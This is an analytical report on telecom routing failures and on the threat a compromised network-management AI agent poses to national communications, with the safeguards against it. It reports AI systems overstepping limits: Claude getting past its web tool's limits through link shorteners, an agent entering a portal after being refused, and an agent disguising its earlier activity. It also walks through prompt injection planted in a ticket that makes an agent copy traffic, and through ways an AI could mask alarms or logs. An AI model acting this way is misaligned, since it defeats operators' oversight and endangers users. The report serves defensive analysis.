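Encryption protects a web connection only if the certificate belongs to the real site. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name, often by asking them to place a random value on the site and then fetching it. If an attacker has diverted traffic for the site, the authority's request goes to the attacker's server, which returns the right value, and the authority issues the attacker a valid certificate.

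*Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, a 2018 study, used route hijacks on the live internet to obtain bogus certificates from all of the five largest certificate authorities. It also examined 1.8 million certificates and found that 72 per cent of the domains were open to hijacks using smaller address blocks. In 2022, criminals hijacked routes to obtain a certificate and attack users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange.

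Certificate authorities responded by checking from several places, since a local hijack is unlikely to fool them all. Certificate issuers and browser makers made this a requirement in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024). The rule, *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, requires the locations to be at least 500 kilometres apart. The minimum number of remote locations rose from two in 2025 to four in June 2026, and will rise to five on 15 December 2026. With up to five remote locations, one may return a different result from the main location. With six or more, two may.

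A simple calculation shows why this works against local hijacks but much less well against widespread ones. Suppose each location has the same independent chance *p* of being diverted. With a main location and four remote ones, of which one may disagree, the attacker succeeds with probability

*p* × [*p*⁴ + 4*p*³(1 − *p*)]

| Chance that each location is diverted | One location | Main location and four others | Main location and six others |
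|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 72% | 72% | 49% | 56% |

When a hijack reaches a fifth of the internet, checks from four remote locations make the attacker about 40 times less likely to succeed. When it reaches 72 per cent, as in the Softaculous case, the attacker succeeds about half the time. At that level, six locations do slightly worse than four, because the rule allows two to disagree instead of one. These figures assume that the locations are independent, which real ones are not, and an authority can require more agreement than the rule does. But the rule also sets no limit on the number of attempts, and an attacker can wait until the false route has spread further.

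The Softaculous attacker obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt, which was then checking domain control from a main location and four remote ones (Let's Encrypt, 2026). The false route had spread so widely that enough of these locations reached the attacker's server for the check to pass. The certificate covered several of the company's domains, and customers whose connections were diverted saw no warning. The ballot was meant to protect against false routes for blocks of the same size as the genuine one. This hijack used a smaller block, which the ballot's designers had not promised to protect against.

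Let's Encrypt scheduled a switch to six remote checking locations for 10 November 2026. This should make local hijacks even harder, but tighter signed records would probably do more against an attack like the one in August. Hetzner's genuine route would then have kept competing with the false one, so some of the locations would have reached the real server and returned a different result.

### Facebook's outage in 2021

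A false route works only if other networks accept it, but a company can disconnect itself from the internet without their cooperation. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Around 3.5 billion people used the company's services at least once a month.

Facebook's engineering department published an account the next day. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess the spare capacity of the company's backbone, but it took down every backbone link between the data centres. An audit tool was supposed to block dangerous commands, but it missed this one because of a bug.

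An automatic safety measure then made Facebook's name servers unreachable. These servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses, were designed to withdraw their BGP routes if they lost contact with the data centres. That makes sense when one site has a fault, because users go to another. This time every site lost contact and withdrew its routes, so the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook even though the name servers were still running.

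The engineers could not repair the network remotely because both the normal connections and the separate emergency network were down. Many of the internal tools for investigating the outage depended on the same name servers. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where measures to keep intruders out slowed them down. They also had to restore services gradually, since a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems.

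No phone carrier failed, so the outage did not directly block emergency calls. But an automated check of the kind that could supervise an AI agent had failed when it was needed.

### Rogers in 2022

The mobile and fixed networks of Rogers, one of Canada's largest carriers, failed on 8 July 2022. More than 12 million customers lost service, many for about 26 hours. Debit card payments failed across the country because the Interac payment network relied on Rogers.

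The consultancy Xona Partners reviewed the Rogers outage for Canada's telecom regulator. Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network. Early on the morning of the outage, staff removed a filter from the routers that passed routes to the core. This sent a flood of routes to the core routers, which had no limit on how many they would accept and crashed within minutes. The mobile and fixed networks shared a core, so neither could back up the other.

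Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk. But its rating method took account of earlier successes, and by the sixth phase Rogers had lowered the rating to "low", which meant less scrutiny. An operator could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent by supervising it less after a run of successful changes, even though the next change is of a different kind.

Engineers lost access to the routers because the management network depended on the core that had failed. Many also used Rogers phones and could not contact one another until they got SIM cards from rival carriers. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. CISA later advised keeping management traffic on a physically separate network, which would help against intruders and would also have helped in this outage.

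Many Rogers customers could not reach 911. A phone without service from its own carrier can normally make an emergency call over another network, but Rogers' towers were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to them even though the core network could not complete the calls. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many 911 calls failed.

### Optus in 2023

More than 10 million people lost service when the network of the Australian carrier Optus failed on 8 November 2023. Optus told a Senate inquiry that the outage began when routing information changed after a software upgrade at an international exchange network run by its parent company, Singtel. About 90 Optus routers received more routes than their preset safety limits allowed and disconnected themselves from the core network. Singtel disputed that its upgrade was the root cause and pointed to the limits on Optus's routers.

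Optus's routers had protective limits that Rogers' core routers had lacked. The limits kept the routers from being overwhelmed, but many routers had the same settings and so disconnected at the same time. Staff could not reach some of them remotely and had to travel to sites around the country to reconnect or restart them. Most services were down for much of the day.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority found that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency number, Triple Zero. Optus had first reported 228 failed calls. The company failed to carry out 369 welfare checks on people who had tried to call, and it paid more than A$12 million in penalties. Like Rogers' towers, some Optus towers had kept transmitting, which prevented phones from switching to another carrier for emergency calls.

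Facebook, Rogers and Optus all had spare equipment in their networks, but spare equipment helps little when one change affects both it and the main equipment. One mistaken change by an authorised person caused the Rogers outage, while the Kyivstar hackers had to spend months gaining the access they needed to cause an outage on a similar scale.

### Automation in recent incidents

The clearest recent case of automation misdirecting traffic happened at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) attributes it to an error in an automated routing policy change, which caused a Miami router to announce routes that should have stayed inside the network. For 25 minutes, traffic from outside networks flowed into Miami, congesting some of Cloudflare's backbone links. Cloudflare's filters discarded some of this traffic, and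 losses reached 12 gigabits per second, according to ThaiCERT's *Cloudflare Explains 12 Gbps Traffic Drop Caused by BGP Leak* (2026).

A month later, another configuration change at Cloudflare withdrew the routes of some customers who had brought their own addresses to its network. Cloudflare was applying the change gradually, and engineers reversed it before it reached every customer (Cloudflare, 2026). They still had to restore about 300 address blocks by hand, because a software bug had deleted the settings needed to bring them back. Rogers and Facebook would have fared much better if they had applied their changes this gradually.

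Neither account gives a learned model or an AI agent as the cause. "Automated" can describe a script that applies an engineer's instructions to many routers, and such scripts have caused outages for years. When an upgrade at Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls in September 2025, the company blamed staff who had not followed procedure. There seems to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI system's own decision diverted backbone traffic or caused a national outage. But carriers rarely disclose which software proposed or approved a change, so an AI's part in what looks like an ordinary configuration error might never become public.

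## What a compromised management AI could do

Nobody has demonstrated that a compromised management AI could intercept, divert or cut off communications across a whole country. Whether it could depends on several conditions, some much better supported by evidence than others. An outage is the most plausible result, because someone with broad write access could cause one with a few changes. Copying a large share of a country's traffic is the least plausible, because it would take more network capacity than an attacker could easily hide.

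### Five premises

The argument for national-scale interception has five premises:

1. The AI can change many of the carrier's devices.
2. Its permissions include functions that copy or redirect traffic.
3. The carrier's checks miss the change.
4. The carrier handles much of the nation's traffic.
5. The attacker can read the captured data or profit from it in some other way.

Interception requires all five. An attacker who only wants to cause an outage doesn't have to copy or read anything, and needs to hide the change only until it takes effect.

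Few carriers seem to have given an AI write access to many routers. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* examined 13 operational systems that use language models to help run networks or cloud services. Eight could only read data, and the other five could propose or make limited changes. None demonstrated broad control with independent checks. The survey probably missed a few systems that companies have never described in public. Some provincial networks in China already make certain repairs without approval. Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reports that Deutsche Telekom wants increasingly autonomous networks but will keep human approval for critical changes.

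Researchers are nonetheless aiming for this kind of reach. According to Ameur and colleagues, agents for transport networks mainly configure equipment, enforce security rules and plan traffic. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) favours putting agents in charge. It still warns, on theoretical grounds, that a protocol connecting agents to radio, transport and core equipment could let one prompt injection spread from the edge of the network through all three.

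Many backbone routers can copy or redirect traffic without extra software, and Salt Typhoon's hackers used these functions. An AI could turn on copying if its account can rewrite a router's entire configuration, but not if it can only switch traffic between existing tunnels. Carriers don't publish what access these accounts have, so outsiders can hardly check whether an AI could do this.

More evidence shows that checks can fail. Facebook's audit tool missed the command that took down its backbone. In the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, agents made an attacker's false diagnosis more convincing. None of the 13 systems in the survey had been tested on the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, making it and undoing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that some organisations check an agent's permissions only when the agent starts up, so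 it may keep acting on an approval that no longer applies.

An attacker intercepting traffic has to escape notice every day. If the carrier has a 1 per cent chance of discovering the change on any given day, the attacker has about a 40 per cent chance (0.99⁹⁰) of lasting 90 days. If the daily chance is 5 per cent, the attacker's chance falls to about 1 per cent. Salt Typhoon kept access to one carrier for about 18 months. A daily discovery chance of about 0.13 per cent would give an attacker even odds of lasting that long. This suggests that at least one large carrier's checks were very weak, although one long intrusion is not a fair sample.

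How much of a nation's traffic one carrier handles varies widely. Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering*, studied 75 countries that depend mainly on paid transit carriers for their international connections. Using BGP routes from March 2020, they scored each carrier's influence over traffic entering a country. Seen from one vantage point, the score is

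Σ (*a* / *A*) × (1 / *d*)

The sum covers every block of addresses that the carrier passes traffic towards, where *a* is the number of the country's addresses in the block, *A* is the country's total, and *d* is how many networks away the block is. The researchers then averaged the results from many vantage points. A carrier that directly supplies the networks holding half of a country's addresses scores 0.5. A carrier that supplies the whole country through one intermediary also scores 0.5, even though it could observe traffic to every address. The score can therefore understate how much traffic a carrier could observe.

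In the median country, the most influential carrier handled traffic towards 35 per cent of the addresses, and in 34 countries the figure was above 40 per cent. The leading carrier scored 0.96 in Cuba but 0.17 in Turkey. Lumen, an American company that Salt Typhoon later breached, ranked among the top five carriers in 25 of the countries, so an intrusion there could expose traffic bound for many other places.

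The study is limited evidence for this premise because Gamero-Garrido and colleagues chose countries that were likely to be exposed, counted addresses instead of traffic, and looked only at traffic arriving from abroad. For countries with several large carriers, past outages are more informative. The failures at Rogers, Optus and Kyivstar each cut off at least 10 million people.

Encryption makes the last premise false for much of the content on a backbone, but not for metadata or for ordinary calls and texts.

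The five premises are also connected, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent. A carrier that lets an AI rewrite any router has probably also given it the copying functions, and may have stopped reviewing every change. The overall risk at such a carrier could be much higher than the industry average.

### What each level of access allows

Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies how AI might escape human control, recommends in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looking beyond the model itself to its deployment context, affordances and permissions. The full report (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers disagree about which capabilities would let an AI escape control, but an organisation can already examine and restrict these three factors.

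An AI's deployment context includes both its environment and its job. A carrier may use one AI to summarise old fault tickets and another to configure routers, but only the second could cut off a city's communications. Stix and colleagues count critical national infrastructure among the high-stakes environments, where a malfunction can do severe damage and spread before people have time to respond.

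Affordances are the resources and opportunities an AI has for affecting the world, such as a connection to a router's management interface. Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take with them. An AI that can connect to a router through a read-only account has the affordance but lacks permission to change anything. Apollo designed the framework for AI that malfunctions or pursues the wrong goals, but it applies equally well to attacks, because someone who takes over an AI gains its affordances and permissions.

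*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes each level of autonomy by the tools an AI can use to read, the tools it can use to make changes, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as an approval or an automatic test. Two agents with identical accounts can therefore pose very different risks if only one has to wait for approval.

The table below applies these ideas to a carrier, assuming that the attacker has no other access and that the carrier's limits work as intended.

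| What the AI may do | Interception | Diversion | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Leak metadata, network maps and any passwords in the data it reads | None directly, but it could hide someone else's change | None directly, but it could hide a fault or raise false alarms |
| Recommend | Only if an engineer approves a harmful change | Only if an engineer approves | Only if an engineer approves |
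| Act within limits | Only if the permitted actions include copying | Move traffic among permitted paths | Overload links or interrupt services in one area |
| Act freely | Copy selected traffic at many routers | Change paths and BGP policy | Shut down links across the network |
| Reach the intercept system | Tap chosen people and see whom the authorities are watching | Little | Stop or corrupt authorised taps |

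A compromised management AI could do harm even with read-only access. Salt Typhoon stole network diagrams and equipment lists, and a monitoring AI may read both every day. *AgentxGCore* (2026), which tested agents in a mobile core, warns that a carrier using a remote model has to send information about its network to outside servers. This could expose internal policies, performance figures and user information without anyone changing a router.

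When an AI can only recommend changes, the engineer who reviews them becomes the main safeguard. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes how this safeguard could fail in a hypothetical electricity grid. An attacker tampers with a document that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it because it looks consistent with normal procedure. An engineer handling a routing fault at three in the morning could make the same mistake.

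An AI can also cause harm indirectly while staying within its permissions. If it moves traffic to another approved path, an attacker who already controls a router on that path could read the traffic while every link keeps working.

A management AI that can act freely can disrupt service even when nobody is attacking. *AgentxGCore* reports that general-purpose models sometimes planned badly or made things up, and warns that an agent with full control could repeatedly switch network functions on and off, interrupting users' sessions.

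An AI with broad control of a carrier's routers could copy traffic without using the intercept system. Access to that system would let the AI copy traffic more precisely, but a carrier that follows ETSI's standard would not give a management AI authority over it.

A compromise without an attacker would probably cause a different kind of harm. An AI that breaks its instructions to finish a repair has no obvious use for a minister's phone calls and nobody to send them to. It could more easily cause an outage, or remove a security setting that blocked the repair and leave an opening for someone else.

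*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) turns Apollo's framework into a procedure. The first step is to test an AI on realistic questions and list what it would need to carry out its wrong answers. The second is to remove whatever the wrong answers require and the right answer does not. In the paper's example, an assistant that handles classified notes keeps eight of its ten permissions, but can no longer write new classification labels into the notes or summarise lines that have no label.

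For a carrier, the same procedure might let a fault-repair agent read measurements and switch tunnels but not copy customers' traffic to another address. However, engineers sometimes copy traffic to diagnose faults, so an agent that does their job may need the same function. Pistillo and colleagues also acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the test questions. A harmful action that no question covers would stay possible.

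### How much traffic an attacker could copy

Suppose a carrier's backbone carries 50 terabits per second (Tb/s), or 50,000 Gb/s. Copying 1 per cent of the traffic produces

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 Gb/s

There are 8 bits in a byte and 86,400 seconds in a day, so this amounts to

500 ÷ 8 × 86,400 = 5,400,000 gigabytes, or 5.4 petabytes a day

The attacker would need the equivalent of five fully loaded 100 Gb/s links to take the data away, and about 270 hard drives of 20 terabytes each to store one day's data. If the copies crossed an average of three backbone links on their way out of the carrier's network, they would add 1,500 Gb/s to the combined load on its links. Engineers who plan capacity would have a good chance of noticing the increase, even if the AI suppressed every security alarm. Much of the stolen content would also be encrypted.

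A more selective attacker needs far less. Suppose the carrier has 30 million subscribers, each of whom generates 100 records of 200 bytes a day. The attacker also wants to hear every call made by 1,000 chosen people, who each talk for an hour a day at 100 kilobits per second.

| What the attacker copies | Average rate | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 50,000 Gb/s | 540 petabytes |
| 1% of traffic | 500 Gb/s | 5.4 petabytes |
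| Metadata on 30 million subscribers | 0.06 Gb/s | 600 gigabytes |
| Calls of 1,000 people | 0.004 Gb/s | 45 gigabytes |

The metadata on every subscriber is 9,000 times smaller than the 1 per cent copy, and the calls would fit on an ordinary laptop. Neither would stand out on a backbone link. National-scale interception is therefore more likely to collect metadata on millions of people and the calls of a few important ones, much like what Salt Typhoon took. This conclusion would hold even if each assumption were several times too high or too low.

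An attacker could sort traffic inside the carrier's network and send out only what looks valuable. This would take less outbound capacity, but the attacker would need a lot of computing power inside the network and would have more equipment to hide.

Capacity similarly limits large diversions. Sending 1 per cent of the carrier's traffic through an attacker's network and back would take 500 Gb/s in each direction. Causing disruption by dropping traffic requires no capacity.

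### Compared with a human intruder

For a change that suits every router, a compromised management AI would be about as fast as a human intruder who has the same access and uses a script. Either could change 10,000 routers in minutes. If an engineer made the change by hand and took two minutes per router, it would take about 333 hours.

AI has a bigger advantage over scripts when the routers differ. A script written for one supplier's equipment may fail on another's, while an agent can read each router's configuration and write a suitable change. An attacker could then do more damage with less knowledge of the network. But the agent would also make mistakes. The best agent in the configuration tests failed about 15 per cent of its tasks on small networks, and a careless change can expose an intruder, as the faulty update did in Greece.

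An AI agent's speed also gives staff less time to react. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Thapa and colleagues note that by the time anyone reviews a decision, its effects may be impossible to reverse. For example, a carrier that restores a router's settings still can't recover call records that have already left the country.

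An AI may also have broader access than any one employee. An agent that handles a fault from start to finish might read alarms, open tickets and change settings, jobs that a carrier could otherwise split among several people. A human intruder might have to steal several accounts to get the same access. But carriers have given people excessive access too, as with the administrator account that the Salt Typhoon hackers took over.

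Changes made by a compromised AI can look legitimate. The agencies describe a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with few privileges manipulates into doing what that person could not do directly. In one hypothetical scenario, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not on the team that should give such orders. The logs record the actions as normal work by a trusted account.

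An intruder with an engineer's stolen password also leaves records that look legitimate. But investigators can ask the engineer, who may remember not logging in at the time, and they can't get a similar answer from an AI agent. They would have to compare the agent's actions with its instructions and recorded reasoning, and the agencies warn that these records can be large, repetitive and hard to interpret.

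Control of the alarms may be the most important difference. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a threat analysis of a network-monitoring agent, describes one scenario in which a planted log entry changes the alarm threshold and another in which the agent mistakes an attack for a normal backup. If the same AI also configures routers, an attacker could control both a harmful change and the alarm that should reveal it. An AI could also leave the logs complete and attach an innocent explanation, without the telltale gap that human intruders create when they delete logs.

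Using an AI also has disadvantages for an attacker. It may refuse a request, misunderstand it or mention it to an engineer. Instructions to the AI create another set of records, and the carrier may be able to stop the AI by suspending one account. Suspending it becomes harder as the carrier relies on it more, because during an outage staff would have to make repairs they may no longer practise.

### One supplier, several carriers

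A human intruder usually has to break into carriers one at a time, although connections between them can make this easier. A fault in a shared AI model could affect several carriers at once. Thapa and colleagues write that tampering with a model, software library, document collection or update service could affect every organisation that uses it. They also note that tools for listing an AI system's dependencies are still immature, so a carrier might not know that it shares a weak point with a competitor.

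Some carriers and equipment makers already share AI suppliers. Deutsche Telekom built its network agents with Google Cloud, and Nokia is also partnering with Google Cloud on agents it will sell to carriers. Having the same supplier makes it possible, but not certain, that the products share a flaw.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a country has three carriers, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious compromise in a given year. The chance that all three suffer one in the same year is

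0.02³ = 0.000008, or 1 in 125,000

Now suppose all three carriers use the same model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone tampers with it in a way that affects every customer. A compromise of all three becomes about 125 times as likely. These figures are invented, but the effect does not depend on their exact values, because even a small chance of a shared fault can be greater than the chance of three separate faults occurring together.

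A fault shared between carriers would also remove one of the best protections against an outage, which is access to a rival network. Kyivstar's customers and Rogers' engineers got by with SIM cards from rival carriers, but those cards would not help much if the rivals had failed for the same reason.

Carriers that share a compromised model would not necessarily suffer the same harm, however. One carrier might let the AI reconfigure routers while another uses it only to summarise tickets. Backbones also differ in their equipment and layout, so an attacker who wanted to harm them all would need a backdoor that does useful damage in each. And carriers have bought routers and exchanges from the same few manufacturers for decades, so much of the risk from shared suppliers is older than AI.

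Thapa and colleagues concede that evidence on how AI failures spread between systems is sparse. Of the 226 sources they kept for detailed review, 157 dealt with new AI capabilities for attack or defence and only 23 with failures that spread. These counts measure what researchers have written about, not how often anything happens, but they show that the warning about shared suppliers has little evidence behind it.

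### The danger that AI adds

A sceptic could reply that intruders have already done all of this without a management AI. They tapped the phone of Greece's prime minister, stole the call records of more than a million Americans and wiped much of Kyivstar's IT infrastructure. The danger AI adds is the difference between what an intruder could do with it and without it, and nobody seems to have measured that.

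Researchers could measure how much a compromised management AI would add to an intruder's capabilities. They could give two teams of testers the same initial access to a copy of a carrier's network, let only one team take over its management AI, and compare how many devices each team reached, how much it copied and how long the defenders took to notice. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) provides part of such a test, a simulated telecom environment in which AI agents can be attacked. The attacks include attempts to make agents change network functions or service policies without authorization. The success rate of these attacks would still have to be compared with a human intruder's results to show what the AI added.

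An AI that catches intruders or replaces dozens of poorly protected administrator accounts could make a carrier safer overall, even though the AI is itself a target. A carrier that gives an AI broad permissions but leaves all the old accounts in place takes on the new risk without the benefit of removing those accounts.

But the sceptic's reply does not show that the added danger is small. Past intruders spent months collecting passwords, learning the layout of networks and tampering with logs. A management AI with write access may have the accounts, the network map and the alarms in one place, so someone who took it over could skip much of that work.

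There seems to be no public report of an attacker taking over a carrier's management AI and using it to intercept, divert or disrupt communications. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few carriers have given an AI write access and none has done so for long. If a group of networks has operated for a combined *n* years without an event, the highest yearly rate consistent with that record is about 3/*n*, using the usual 95 per cent standard. If 20 networks had each run such an AI for two years without a known compromise, the true rate could still be as high as 3/40, or 7.5 per cent per network per year, and higher if some compromises never became known.

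The closest known precedent is Salt Typhoon's use of credentials belonging to automation tools.

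## Safeguards and legal requirements

Carriers can limit the harm a compromised management AI could do, mostly with controls they already need for human staff. No control catches everything, and some that catch mistakes would miss a deliberate interception. The evidence for these controls comes from outages, intrusions and laboratory tests, because there seems to be no published trial of the full set on a live backbone. EU and UK law requires carriers to secure their networks whether or not AI runs them. The US regulator adopted a similar duty in January 2025 and withdrew it ten months later.

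### One change and seven safeguards

Suppose an agent receives a ticket about a congested link between two cities. It drafts new path settings for 40 routers, which would move 25 Gb/s to a route through a third city. That route can carry 100 Gb/s and already carries 60 at night and 85 in the evening. The change would leave the route 85 per cent full at night but, through the agent's own mistake, overload it by 10 Gb/s every evening.

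The draft also contains an instruction, unrelated to congestion, to copy a ministry's traffic to an address outside the network. The agent added it in response to text that an attacker had planted in the ticket.

| Safeguard | Evening overload | Copied traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Miss it, because moving traffic is the agent's job | Block it if the account cannot use copying functions |
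| Check against a model of the network | Catches it if the model includes evening demand | Catches it only if a rule forbids copies to outside addresses |
| Staged rollout and automatic rollback | Catch it if the first stage lasts through an evening | Miss it, because no service fails |
| Human approval | Catches it if the reviewer checks peak load | Catches it if the reviewer reads every line |
| Logs and monitoring the AI cannot alter | Show lost packets on the first evening | Show the new setting, but only after copying has begun |
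| Separate control of the intercept system | No effect | Misses it, because the routers do the copying |
| Emergency access | Lets staff undo the change if they lose normal access | Lets staff remove the setting once they know about it |

### Limits on the AI's account

Narrow permissions are the best protection against the copying, because the routers would reject the setting even if nobody noticed it. Thapa and colleagues call the wider approach "bounded deployment", in which the operator restricts what an AI can reach and how much damage it can do, puts checks between the AI and its tools, and keeps a way to undo its changes. They argue that changing the model alone is rarely the most effective defence. This approach suits carriers, which often can't inspect a supplier's model but control the accounts it uses.

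A limit works only if the AI cannot get around it. Claude, for example, used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its web tool. A carrier should therefore enforce limits in the router or controller, and apply them to any template or script that the agent can edit and another system will later run. It should also check the agent's permissions before every action, not just when the agent starts.

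Tight limits make an agent less useful. An agent that cannot copy traffic, for example, cannot do some kinds of fault diagnosis, although a carrier could leave those to an engineer. Swisscom accepts this trade-off for now and uses agents only "in very restricted cases", according to TahawulTech.

### Testing a change before it goes live

A pre-change check applies the proposed settings to a software model of the network, calculates where each router would send traffic, and compares the result with a list of conditions that must stay true. This addresses a worry of Susan White of the software supplier Netcracker, who said at the panel TahawulTech covered that an AI's successful repair could "create ten more faults somewhere else".

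Good experimental evidence shows that such checks reduce damage. Asadli and colleagues' agent did far less damage when it could run a verifier, but it chose when to run it and could still submit a repair that had failed verification. A carrier could make the check compulsory and run it from an account the agent cannot use. The check itself can also be faulty, as when a bug in Facebook's audit tool let through the command that caused its outage.

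The check also depends on what is on its list and whether its data is accurate. A verifier that calculates only whether traffic arrives would approve both flaws in the sample change, because the ministry's original traffic still reaches its destination and the evening overload involves capacity, which this verifier does not check. An attacker who can falsify traffic measurements could make evening traffic look lighter than it is.

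Language models add another difficulty because they can answer the same request differently each time. Fierce Network's *NGMN* reports that the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN), a group led by mobile operators, thinks carriers will need guardrails that include determinism. A carrier can get much of this determinism by testing the finished settings and installing exactly those. If it instead tests the agent's plan and then asks the agent to carry it out, the agent may write something slightly different.

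### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, the carrier changes a few routers, waits, and continues only if measurements stay normal. Many routers can also restore their old settings automatically unless someone confirms the new ones within a set time. This helps when a bad change cuts off the engineers who would need to reverse it.

Suppose a carrier has 10,000 routers and a change breaks 20 of them, all of one unusual type. If the carrier starts with 100 routers chosen at random, the chance that this group includes at least one of the 20 is

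1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

If it then changes another 1,000, the chance of having encountered the fault rises to about 90 per cent. A first group that includes every type of router would work much better than one chosen at random.

In Cloudflare's February 2026 incident, gradual rollout limited the damage, but missing settings slowed the recovery. Rollback needs an intact copy of the old configuration, kept where neither the change nor the AI can damage it. Fierce Network's *Telco automation and autonomy are not the same thing* (2026) reports a warning from Amazon's cloud division that carriers still need stronger practices for deploying software. Amazon has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells such services, but the Rogers outage also supports it.

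If the carrier installs the sample change at 3 a.m. and watches it for an hour, the route through the third city will look healthy, but it will overload about 15 hours later, in the evening. Waiting through an evening at each stage would catch the overload, but a three-stage repair would then take three days. Rolling back a change also cannot recover traffic that has already left the country.

### What human approval costs

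Approval is the safeguard that carriers mention most often, and it is expensive. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes a day and an engineer needs 10 minutes to review each one properly. That takes

200 × 10 = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours a day

which is more than four engineers can do in eight-hour shifts. It also delays repairs. If a fault has cut off 20,000 customers and the agent's correction waits 15 minutes for a signature, those customers together lose another 5,000 hours of service. Against the fastest traffic floods, approval would come far too late.

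Reviewing only high-impact changes is more practical. If these make up 5 per cent of the total, review time falls to 100 minutes a day. The carrier can't define "high impact" by the number of routers alone, because one line on one router can copy a minister's calls. Changes to BGP policy, accounts, logging and copying functions should probably count as high-impact whatever their size. The carrier should also count related changes together, or an agent could split a 40-router change into 40 small ones that nobody reviews.

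Tired reviewers are a harder problem. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, an engineer who approves everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time. On most days the engineer has no reason to look closely, and the agent's explanation will usually sound sensible even when it is wrong. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many bad network changes engineers catch when an AI proposes them. Carriers could measure this by adding known bad proposals to the review queue and blocking their installation.

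### Logs, intercept systems and emergency access

Logs are most useful when the AI can add to them but cannot change or delete them. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, an agent disguised its earlier activity, but general security monitoring exposed the wider incident after about three days. That supports keeping monitoring separate from the agent, but three days would be a long delay on a backbone. A carrier could shorten it by having independent software compare every router's settings with the approved version every few minutes. The comparison would reveal the copying in the sample change only if the approved version did not already include it.

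The Vodafone Greece case strongly supports separate control of the intercept system, which the company lacked when intruders tapped the prime minister's phone. An AI that manages the network should have no account on the intercept system and no access to its list of targets. This protects the names of people under investigation, even when it cannot stop ordinary routers from copying traffic.

Emergency access means a way to reach routers that does not depend on the network they run. In the outages at Facebook, Rogers and Optus, engineers could not reach some or all of the equipment remotely. A useful design would include separate links, phones from another carrier and login credentials that work when the central server is unreachable. Those credentials are a target, so the carrier must guard them and record their use. Staff also need practice running the network with the AI switched off.

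### Unsanctioned AI in 27 organisations

All of these controls apply only to AI that the carrier knows about. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, covers AI that staff use without approval. It draws on interviews with 32 senior people at 27 Australian infrastructure organisations, seven of them in communications, between December 2025 and April 2026. Staff at 26 of the 27 organisations were using unapproved AI tools, and the other had blocked such tools early. Some interviewees put use as high as 80 or 90 per cent of staff.

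Most of this was ordinary office work, such as drafting reports, looking up regulations and getting help with code. Nobody reported an unsanctioned AI agent, and the researchers found no major incidents. But staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and code to public services, and one organisation's data-leak detection software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. A carrier engineer who pastes a router's configuration into a public chatbot gives an outside company the kind of information that the Salt Typhoon hackers stole.

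Two findings apply more directly to a management AI. Some administrators could install whatever they liked and did so without seeking approval, and their accounts reach the most equipment. Suppliers also switched on AI features in products the organisation had already approved, and one person complained that suppliers "change the model whenever they want". A carrier could therefore test an agent thoroughly and, a month later, be running a different model without having decided to change it.

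Organisations often found that blocking was only partly effective because staff could use their own phones. Many preferred to monitor use and provide approved tools, though these did not fully replace the unapproved ones.

The interviewees were leaders, who have little reason to exaggerate use, so the finding that it is widespread is fairly solid. The finding that there were no hidden agents is less solid, because leaders may not know what their staff do. The sample is also small and covers three sectors in one country, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues do not present it as statistically representative.

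### TM Forum's attempt to make conduct provable

TM Forum, which also certifies carriers' autonomy levels, spent much of 2026 working on how carriers can trust AI agents. In September it urged carriers to limit agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) links this effort to recent incidents in which agents overstepped, including one where an AI system got into an Australian government portal after the portal had refused its request.

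TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy* describes the most concrete result, a project that carriers and suppliers showed at an industry event in June 2026. The project has four parts and aims to stop impostor agents, prompt injection and agents that drift beyond their task. Identity controls admit only approved agents. Policy controls check each action against limits while the agent is running. Observability lets staff follow what happens as agents call tools and one another. Evidence is a record of critical decisions for auditors to examine later.

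In the sample change, the policy check could block the copying, and the record would help investigators trace the copying to the ticket. The overload would pass all four parts because it would result from a permitted change by an approved agent, and the evidence would prove this. Such evidence is useful when something has gone wrong and people disagree about the cause, but it cannot show that a decision was right.

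The project won an award at the event, but TM Forum gives no test results, such as how many attacks the system stopped or how often it blocked legitimate work. The project is evidence that the parts can work together in a demonstration.

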